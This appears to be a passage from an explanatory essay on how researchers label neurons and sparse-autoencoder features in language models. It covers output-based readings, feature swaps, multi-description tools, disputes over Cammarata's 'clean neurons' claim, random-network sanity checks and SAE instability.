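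Liu and Deng looked for such features by calculating how each feature's decoder list would change the queries and keys of the next layer. They then removed the features that seemed most specialised and, for comparison, removed matched features. Removing a feature that the calculation linked to queries typically changed the relevant attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its match. For features linked to keys, the change was 9 to 37 times as large. In most layers of the Gemma models, non-semantic features contributed more to attention than semantic ones, so some of the most influential features may be among the hardest to label from words.

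The calculation needs only weights, so it covers every feature in an SAE. However, it follows a feature's output only to the vocabulary and to the next layer's attention, so it could miss an effect that first passes through several layers of neurons.

### A neuron that adds "John"

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) go back to single neurons and try to take the later layers into account. They read each neuron's output with a tool called the *J-lens*.

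Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced this technique to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, a write-up produced largely by an AI model, gives a simple description of the calculation. A researcher changes the residual stream slightly at one layer and measures how the final layer changes. Averaging over many texts and positions gives a table J, which describes what the later layers typically do with a change made at that layer. To read a neuron's output vector v, the researcher multiplies it by J before multiplying by the unembedding matrix:

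- Direct reading, as in VocabProj: W_U · v
- J-lens reading: W_U · J · v

Suppose an early neuron adds (1, 0) to a stream of two numbers, and the unembedding matrix has (0, 1) for "John". The direct reading gives "John" a score of 0. But if the later layers typically turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), the J-lens reading gives "John" a score of 1.

With this lens, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label, from Transluce's collection, describes when it fires but doesn't mention "John". Passwords and Gospels have almost nothing in common, so an explainer that has to summarise such texts in one phrase is likely to miss the connection. A reader who knows the neuron's output can see at once why it fires on both.

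The sign of the activation matters here. A neuron of this type computes two numbers from its input, a gate g and a second value u, and its activation is

a = g · u / (1 + e^(−g))

With u = −2, the activation a is about −5.7 when g = 3 and about 0.3 when g = −3, because the gate is then nearly closed. The neuron adds a times its fixed vector v to the stream. The gate of the "John" neuron is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron mainly adds a negative multiple of v. This promotes "John", but anyone who read v without checking the sign would conclude that the neuron suppresses it.

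More generally, the study found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, so neurons appear to mix concepts much less than their input labels suggest. This is partly by design, since a neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector. Shone and Dunlap had to test whether that vector usually stands for one concept or a mixture, and their result depends on the lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the J-lens, finds that its readings naturally favour tokens that will come soon and a small number of concepts to which the output is very sensitive. The lens might therefore overlook a weaker second concept, or an effect on something the model writes much later.

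Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier research had suggested that a model represents a concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to compare labels between layers. If the meaning is mostly stable, "adds 'John'" describes a similar effect in layers 20 and 28, and researchers can use output labels to follow a concept through the model.

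To make a model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons. This fits Huang and colleagues' earlier result that replacing a single GPT-2 XL neuron never changed the answer. But the neurons Shone and Dunlap changed generally represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron that adds "John" can therefore be one of many that help the model name the Gospel's author, even if the model still gives the right answer without it.

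Output readings also seem useful for changing a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by both what made them fire and what they contributed, then used the neurons' output vectors to steer several models. The vectors worked about as well as methods that require training. The readings were evidently accurate enough to help choose neurons, though this doesn't show that they were complete.

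### Replacing Texas with California

All these methods describe what a part promotes in general, but a reader may also want to know what it contributed to a particular answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude arrives at "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features between "Dallas" and "Austin" that they labelled "Texas", which suggested that Claude first identifies the state and then its capital, as a person probably would.

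To test this, they replaced the activity of the "Texas" features with that of "California" features. The answer changed to "Sacramento", the capital of California.

This result is much stronger evidence for the label than a score based on activations. If the researchers had only switched the Texas features off and the model had stopped answering "Austin", the features might just have been necessary for the model to work properly, as many parts are. Here the label made it possible to correctly predict a specific new answer. The rest of the model evidently used the features as information about which state the question concerned. A label such as "text about Texas" would fit the same activations but wouldn't lead anyone to expect "Sacramento".

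The result doesn't rule out every other label. If the feature labelled "Texas" only promoted "Austin" and the one labelled "California" only promoted "Sacramento", swapping them would change the answer in the same way. A question about the state's largest city would distinguish the two explanations. Swapping the features should change the answer from "Houston" to "Los Angeles" if they represent the state, but not if they only promote capitals. One successful swap also doesn't show what the Texas features do in other texts, such as a recipe for chilli.

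The features also aren't components of Claude itself. The researchers trained a substitute model to imitate the calculations in Claude's layers with features that are easier to interpret. They traced the path from "Dallas" to "Austin" through this substitute, then tested the path by making the corresponding changes to Claude's own activations. The change to "Sacramento" therefore shows that Claude's activations contain directions that carry information about the state, and that changing them changes the answer. But it doesn't show that Claude has a separate part with the boundaries that the substitute gives to "Texas".

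*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of Anthropic's work, acknowledges that some of what researchers see may come from the tools rather than the underlying model. It also reports that people need a few hours to understand the traced paths, even for prompts of tens of words. Researchers can therefore test only a small selection of labels this thoroughly, while directories contain hundreds of thousands. Arora and colleagues avoid the substitute by tracing paths through the model's own neurons, though someone still has to interpret what each neuron contributes.

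### From an effect to a function

On Cummins's account, an effect is a causal-role function when it helps explain a capacity of the whole system. The Texas example meets this condition well. The model can complete sentences about the capital of the state that contains a given city. The analysis divides this capacity into two simpler steps, finding the state and finding its capital, and the Texas features pass the result of the first step to the second. The experiment therefore supports an informative answer to what these features are for, in Cummins's sense.

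An output label such as "promotes 'war'" describes only an effect. To attribute a function to the feature, a researcher would have to name a capacity, such as completing stock phrases, and explain how the feature works with other parts to produce "trade war" in one place and "price war" in another. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, move towards such explanations by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output.

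The kind of intervention matters too. TokenChange forces a feature on in random passages, where it would normally be inactive, so it shows what the feature can do. Removing a feature from a text where it fires shows what it contributes there, but other parts of the model may do the same job. The answer may therefore stay the same without the "John" neuron even if that neuron helped produce it. To make a good case that a part has a particular function, researchers need to use both kinds of intervention on texts where the part normally fires.

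Output tests can distinguish some parts that activations can't. Of the four versions of N compared earlier, any of these tests would identify the one whose outgoing weights were edited to zero. But they couldn't tell the other three apart, even though only the hand-written copy has an author who could explain why it is there.

Effects also don't distinguish a useful contribution from a by-product. An intervention would confirm N's effect after "news" just as clearly as its effect after "keys". Or suppose someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Georgia, and the Texas features fire and Claude answers "Austin". Replacing them with features for Georgia might correct the answer to "Atlanta", which would show how the mistake came about. But the experiment would work the same way if "Austin" had been right. The answer is wrong because of where the city is, which the experiment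 doesn't test. To learn why the model has Texas features at all, researchers would have to go back to its training and find out which errors those features helped to reduce.

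## What does a single label hide when a part does several things?

The swap from Texas to California tested one thing those features do. A part may do several things, but a label of a few words can usually describe only one. The label "delivery charges and shipping offers", written from neuron 2,760's strongest examples, leaves out the neuron's weaker response to midwives delivering babies.

A good simulation score doesn't rule out such a gap. Suppose that out of 10,000 texts, the neuron activates at 9 on 100 texts about shipping, at 3 on 100 texts about midwives and at 0 on the rest. A simulator using the label predicts 9 for the shipping texts and 0 for everything else. The label misses half of the texts that activate the neuron, but the correlation is still about 0.95. Correlation uses squared deviations from the mean, so a text at 9 counts about nine times as much as a text at 3.

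A label can also leave out a behaviour because it is rare. Suppose texts about midwives activated the neuron as strongly as texts about shipping, but made up only 1 in 50 of the strongest texts. A set of 20 strong texts would then contain none about midwives about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Otherwise, the explainer would usually get one text about midwives and 19 about shipping, and might reasonably treat the one as noise.

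### One neuron, several collections of text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, is an early demonstration of the problem. In each of several collections of text, the researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The top sentences in one collection could share a pattern so obvious that a reader would feel sure what the neuron meant, but the top sentences for the same neuron in another collection would share a different pattern.

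The researchers traced this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the texts, since an ordinary collection covers only a small part of possible English. Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion, so labelling features instead of neurons doesn't remove the risk.

Neuron 2,760 would look like a shipping neuron if the tool used only emails from web shops, and like a childbirth neuron if it used only notes from a maternity ward. Either label would pass a test on new texts from the same collection, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing on more than one dataset.

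But a neuron that responds to two patterns may still have only one job. Shipping offers and maternity notes both contain the word "delivery", and the neuron might be responding to that word. In that case, both labels are too narrow.

### Keeping more than one description

One remedy is to stop asking for a single phrase. *NeuronScope*, a method from January 2026, uses language models in four steps:

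1. GPT-4o gets the texts that fire a neuron most strongly and writes long, rough explanations that keep every plausible cue.
2. GPT-4o splits these into separate conditions, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'".
3. An embedding model turns each condition into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and an algorithm groups conditions with similar lists.
4. For each group, the tool takes the most central condition and has GPT-4o rewrite it up to five times, with eight versions each time, keeping whichever version best predicts the neuron's activations.

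The researchers tried this on 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models:

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Average score without rewriting | Average score with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. But both columns come from versions of the tool that keep several descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show whether several descriptions work better than one.

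The study's only comparison with single labels is to print some of its descriptions next to ones made with Transluce's method. The Transluce label for one Llama neuron is small American university towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope's three descriptions for the same neuron are the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town or city in the world. Each description includes the one before it, so they look more like three guesses at one function than descriptions of three separate functions. The broadest also covers London and Lagos, and a reader would probably be better off with the single label.

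The number of descriptions is a poor count of a neuron's meanings, because the tool groups sentences that GPT-4o wrote and can count one idea twice if GPT-4o words it in two ways. One neuron had six descriptions, including the "#" that starts a comment in Python and the first character of a line that starts a comment. The researchers also chose the neurons that fired most often in each layer, which may respond to more things than a typical neuron does.

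*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to consider several explanations of an SAE feature at once. The model writes texts to test each explanation, records how strongly the feature fires on them, and revises or drops explanations that fail. *SAGE* reports that the surviving explanations predict activations better than those from earlier methods, and are more useful for writing new texts that activate the feature. Because the model writes its own test texts, it can check cases missing from the collected examples. For neuron 2,760, it could try "She delivered the speech without notes".

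### Grouping texts by what caused the firing

We can also count a part's jobs by looking at how the rest of the network makes it fire. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this called CircuitLens. It works on the features of a *transcoder*, a network trained to imitate a whole layer of neurons using features that rarely fire.

For each feature, CircuitLens draws 100 texts from the full range of activations. It then calculates which earlier features, and which of the model's attention heads (the units that move information between positions), contributed most to the firing in each text. If A and B are the sets of contributors for two texts, their similarity is the number of contributors they share divided by the number in either set:

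J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a text about parcels activates a feature through three contributors, "price", "web shop" and "the word delivery", and a text about midwives activates it through "hospital", "baby" and "the word delivery". The texts share one contributor out of five, so J is 0.2, and the tool would probably put them in different groups. If "the word delivery" were the only contributor for both texts, J would be 1. Because the groups don't depend on anyone's wording, the method is better suited than NeuronScope to deciding whether shipping and childbirth are separate jobs.

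An explainer model then describes each group using only the words that contributed to the firing. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that explainers given whole texts with the activations highlighted often produce phrases such as "variety of words on variety of topics".

In Gemma-2-2B, the tool found an average of 1.05 groups per feature in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. The higher numbers are surprising because each of these features is supposed to have one meaning. But the counts depend on the grouping algorithm's settings, and the researchers think that some groups are variants of one larger circuit. One feature in layer 12 had several groups of texts with no clear common subject. Hiding the irrelevant words revealed that each group involved a reference to something definite or already mentioned, as with "the", "this" or "the latter", which a label based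 on topics would have missed.

The researchers had a language model judge the descriptions. It rated very few of the circuit-based descriptions extremely unclear, but many more of those based on activations alone. The tool's descriptions from 24 million tokens of text were competitive with, and sometimes better than, activation-based ones from 2.3 billion. None of the methods did well at describing what a feature does to the output.

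In its last step, CircuitLens merges the groups' descriptions into one, so a reader who sees only the final label can't tell how many groups there were. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found that smooth summaries like this lose accuracy.

### The cat and car neuron

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons that seem to do several things actually do one. He had helped write the 2020 essay that made an image-network neuron famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he had started the OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2 XL. In a passage that *I Can See Everything* quotes, he looks again at the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron, asks what single thing they might show, and decides almost at once that it is a V shape.

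The neuron's responses to other images give this reading some support. It also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes inhibit it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The Hindustan Times reports that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This claim is weaker than saying that the neuron detects V shapes in general.

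Cammarata thinks people misread such neurons because they look for groups of nouns. He reports more than a hundred neurons in the same network that respond to a pose, such as the direction something faces, whether it is a dog or a car.

He proposes that the remaining mixtures may come from *recursive generalization* rather than superposition. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then extends to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

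His best evidence against superposition comes from retraining the image network. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% were. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, a network of the same size should have kept them. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. This evidence is weaker because he relied on his own judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

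### Ninety per cent of what?

For language models, Cammarata gives an estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts *poles*, meaning a neuron's positive and negative sides taken separately:

| Share of neuron poles | What the audits found |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
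| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

Neurons look simpler when their positive and negative poles are counted separately. The Llama neuron that takes high values for the eastern United States and strongly negative ones for Seattle would count as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole (0.9 × 0.9).

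The estimate also allows for offshoots, which a label for the main job would leave out. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and one for Donald Trump that fires weakly on MAGA hats. Switching off the Titanic neuron to remove a model's knowledge of the ship would also slightly change how the model handles steam engines.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on the layer, the cut-off for weak activations and what the auditor accepts as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one. Tools can also report separate jobs where there is only one. His tool listed some "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only earlier words. He asks readers to treat the percentages as a rough guide.

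The share of neurons that count as interpretable depends on the standard used. In 2023, the OpenAI project counted about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, and the model's weights haven't changed since 2019, so the whole increase comes from better tools or an easier standard. In 2023, a label had to predict activations well, whereas the new figure is based on a judgement that a neuron has one main meaning. *I Can See Everything* makes a similar point about the jump from 1.7% to 90%, which also involves a change of model.

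### Labels from agents that experiment

Cammarata had promised technical results, and he and four colleagues published some on 10 November. Tigges and colleagues studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses a small share of its neurons on each token.

They first tested whether weak activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its highest 3% and lowest 3% of activations. This partly supports labels based on strong examples, because the weaker activations they leave out have little effect on average.

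An average can hide large local effects, though. Suppose the error was 2.0 per token, so a 2.9% increase is 0.058. If the whole increase fell on 1 token in 100, the error on each of those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the correct token about 1/330 of its earlier probability (e^5.8 ≈ 330). The study also includes a section on restoring the model's reasoning with what it calls double-negative activations, which suggests that a simple cut harmed reasoning more than the average implies.

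Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons drove it in each text and which later neurons used its output. They grouped these small circuits into *modes*, so two very different texts belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way. Most neurons had one mode, or one that affected the output far more than the others did. The rest had only a few. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

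One mode can be much more common than the others. One neuron in the study has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would describe most of what the neuron does, but someone relying on that label would be surprised to find the neuron active in a report about a tornado in Oklahoma.

The researchers then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions. They tested these in several ways:

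- A judge model with the description could tell texts that fired the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers switched a neuron off, put back activations simulated from its description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the range of strong activations, it repaired 73% of what could be repaired.
- A model used the description to write new texts, some of which fired the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

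The 73% is a share of the best possible repair. If switching off a neuron raised the error by 0.010 and the best possible repair would undo 0.008 of that increase, the simulated activations would undo about 0.0058. This test is better than a simple correlation because it weights a neuron's activations by how much the model's performance depends on them.

The 95% is less informative, because random texts rarely expose a label that is too broad, as the low precision of labels with good detection scores showed. The texts written to match the label are better evidence, since a vague label would hardly help anyone write a text that made the feature fire more strongly than 10 billion tokens of existing text did. But these texts are weak evidence about the feature's rare modes, because a writer aiming for the strongest firing will use the main mode and, given the label "Colorado", has no reason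 to try tornadoes.

Independent research gives some support for using neurons as units of analysis. Arora and colleagues, who don't work for Goodfire, found that tracing a computation takes about as few neurons as SAE features, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Neither result shows how many different things make a neuron fire.

Goodfire also sells interpretability, so it benefits if people believe that networks are readable. Its investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. These commercial interests are a reason to want other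 groups to repeat the measurements, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

### The objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

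He also doubts that anyone who studies neurons one at a time can ever know that their understanding is complete. The Hindustan Times reports an example in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the worry is reasonable, because someone could read accurate labels for both neurons and still learn nothing about what the two do together.

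*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites two more critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the post was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture.

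Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A researcher could know the main job of most neurons and still know little about how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Potts was reacting to the essay, three weeks before the companion study appeared. The study's measurements could have come out badly, which answers part of his complaint, but it concerns another model and doesn't test the V shape.

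Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news wasn't a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. He thereby conceded a good part of Nanda's point about completeness, but he didn't answer the complaint that "one meaning" is too loose. Even *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay from Hyperdimensional, allows that Cammarata could be right about the breakthrough but wrong about what it means.

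### Telling a regularity from a loose phrase

People can find something in common among almost any set of things. Parcels, babies and speeches are all things that someone delivers, but they are also all "things that reach other people", a label that covers trains, rumours and colds too. A unifying label devised after looking at the examples will fit them whether or not the network uses the property it describes. Testing the label requires new inputs for which it and a plain list of the known cases give different predictions.

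For neuron 2,760, the tests might look like this:

| New text | "The word 'deliver' in any sense" | "Shipping, and also childbirth" |
|---|---|---|
| "Your parcel will be delivered on Friday" | Fires | Fires |
| "She delivered the speech without notes" | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| "Postage is on us" | Doesn't fire | Fires |
| "The baby was born at noon" | Doesn't fire | Fires |

The speech example can be used to tell the two labels apart because it contains "delivered" but has nothing to do with shipping or childbirth. The postage and baby examples can also be used for this, but the parcel example can't.

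The tests also have to penalise vague labels, because a label that fits almost anything predicts little about when the neuron fires. Suppose the neuron fires on 200 of 10,000 new texts. If the label "the word 'deliver'" fits 250 texts, including 180 of those 200, its precision is 72% and its recall is 90%. The label "things that reach other people" might fit 6,000 texts, including 198 of the 200. Its recall is then 99%, but its precision is 3.3%, barely above the 2% expected from choosing texts at random.

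The same approach works for the cat and car neuron. A V-shape detector should fire on a paper plane or a slice of pizza, but not on a round-faced cat or a boxy van seen from the front. A neuron that mixes cats and cars should do the opposite. If the neuron fires on V shapes much more strongly when they belong to cats or cars, the revised version of Cammarata's claim describes it better. The pool table and the flames are evidence of this kind, though weaker if he found them before he chose the label.

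People who haven't seen the activations should decide which images contain a V. A dobermann has a narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, so some people would have expected it to activate the neuron. If judges can't agree on such cases, the label is too vague to test, and Nanda's complaint is justified.

*I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's most convincing example, a neuron in a language model. It fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them. Nobody can adjust a decoded string to fit a label, so this is better evidence than a resemblance between pictures. Translating the Bengali leaves more room to fit the label, because a word often has several translations.

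Even here, a new input could distinguish between two explanations. Base64 encodes characters in groups of three, so "product" becomes "cHJvZHVjdA==", but "a product" becomes "YSBwcm9kdWN0", which doesn't contain "cHJ". If the neuron fires on both, it responds to the "pr" that the code represents. If it fires only on the first, it may have learned "cHJ" as one more spelling, which a label should list separately.

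Recursive generalization is harder to test in this way, because a chain of small steps can connect almost anything. Nobody who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" would predict that it also detects "do it yourself". But the chain can be checked against copies of the model saved during training, which should show the neuron responding to "diy" before it responds to the full phrase. If the responses appear in another order, the chain was made up afterwards. If the order is right, the chain explains why one neuron detects both "iy" and "do it yourself", but a reader who wants to know when the neuron fires still needs both entries in the label.

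## Is the labelled part a real part of the network?

A neuron that fires on "pr" is a unit of the network, since the developers chose how many neurons each layer has and the network computes each one's output whenever it runs. It is less clear that a feature is part of the network, because the network runs without the SAE, and which directions become features depends on the SAE's own training. Anyone who labels a feature is therefore claiming both that the network has such a part and that the part does what the label describes.

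Code comments rarely raise this problem. The web shop's programmer decided where the delivery function begins and ends. She could have put the 50-euro test in its own function without changing the program's behaviour, so boundaries in code are also a matter of choice. But she had a reason for her choice, perhaps that the checkout page needs the fee as a single number, and other code calls the function by name. The boundary is part of her design intent. An SAE's boundaries come from training it to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features. A direction can become a feature because that reduces the activation the SAE needs, even if no later layer of the network treats it as a unit.

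### Features of a network that has learned nothing

If good labels showed that a network has the parts they describe, a network with random weights shouldn't produce any. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which they revised in January 2026, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

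- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, matched to the originals in mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model)
- a control, in which a token got new random numbers every time it appeared, so that "small" never entered the model in the same form twice

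A language model wrote labels for 100 features sampled from each SAE, and the labels were scored mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored worse than the trained ones.

A network with random weights still processes "small" in much the same way each time it appears, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can give the word its own feature. One feature from a randomised model fired on "small" in passages about dogs and product sizes. Another fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", though its label described people or organisations with authority over something. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve or even sharpen structure already in the text, but they do not establish the cause.

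A feature of a fully randomised network has no function on any of the three accounts. Nobody designed it, training didn't shape it, and it has no interesting causal role because the network predicts text too badly to have any capacity the feature could contribute to. Its label can still score about as well as the label of a feature in a trained network, so a high average score is no evidence that training built the parts the labels describe.

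The researchers don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If p_i is the share of the activation that falls on token i, the spread in bits is

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

A feature that fires only on "small" has a spread of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has a spread of 3. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Only trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels, as you would expect from a feature for a subject rather than a word. Heap and colleagues accept that some features reflect learned computation, and object only to inferring this from averages. They also acknowledge that spread doesn't directly measure how abstract a feature is, and that they tested only one family of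 models.

### Random directions with good labels

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their most successful version, each feature's direction had to keep a *cosine similarity* of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

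The labels of these features had an average detection score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the labels of an ordinary SAE's features. The researchers used the features to edit facts, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan but still output that Parisians speak French. The constrained SAE scored 0.73 on this editing test and the ordinary one scored 0.72.

The constraint still allows these features to learn a great deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), whereas two random directions in a model of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning the directions therefore helps, but less than one would expect if the network had one correct set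 of features and SAEs found it.

The editing result bears on whether interventions can settle which features are real. In this test, a training procedure picks a set of features to change, and the edit can succeed even if none of those features is labelled correctly.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to count how many an SAE found. In the more realistic of two set-ups, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all among the most frequent, although the SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth type recovered 43%. The researchers call their results a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

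### Training the same SAE twice

If SAEs uncovered parts that were already there, two training runs on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs, once comparing what makes a feature fire and once comparing what it writes back. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the earlier toy dictionary, "cat" (1, 1, 0) and "chair" (1, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.5, so they would count as different features.

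Two runs of an SAE with about 33,000 features on a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features. Two runs of an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

Features that appeared in many runs had better labels on average, but a feature from a single run could also have a good label. One such label described abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, so someone who used only that run's SAE might never have learned that the model has a part for these abbreviations.

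Agreement between runs depends on how researchers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, smaller dictionaries and an older type of SAE, and they note that earlier studies of that older type on GPT-2 had reported more than 90% overlap. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features was 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token SAE, and in several settings their labels scored higher. A good label score therefore doesn't indicate that another run would find the same feature.

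Unstable features aren't necessarily noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite research by Gerasimov and others, who found that such features contribute little to the reconstruction and cluster in small regions that recur from run to run. Different runs may produce the same region but with different axes. Similarly, a farm 3 km east and 4 km north of a village can be located just as exactly as 5 km along a straight road from the village, without using "north". A label describes an axis, so a label that is accurate in one run can have no matching axis in the next.

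### How features change as the dictionary grows

Researchers also choose the number of features, and in a larger dictionary a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of one feature that fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fires on tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a problem in itself, because both features are easy to find.

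They were more worried about *absorption*, in which a narrow feature fires in place of a broad one on some of the inputs the broad one should detect. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 seemed to detect tokens starting with S and scored 0.81 on a combined measure of precision and recall. But it did not fire on "short". Feature 1085, a feature for the word "short", fired instead.

The SAE's objective explains why. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The network's activation on "short" contains s + h, and an SAE can reconstruct this in two ways:

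| Solution | What fires on "short" | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | s at 1 and h at 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | One feature that points along s + h, at √2 | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but many SAEs are penalised for total activation, which absorption reduces. The "starts with S" feature then must not fire on "short", or the SAE would add s twice. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. An SAE recovered four invented features perfectly when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one fired only if another did.

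The gap for "short" is in the SAE, since Gemma itself can identify the word's first letter. When the researchers prompted it for that letter, switching off feature 1085 weakened the answer "S" far more than switching off any other feature did. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from that feature.

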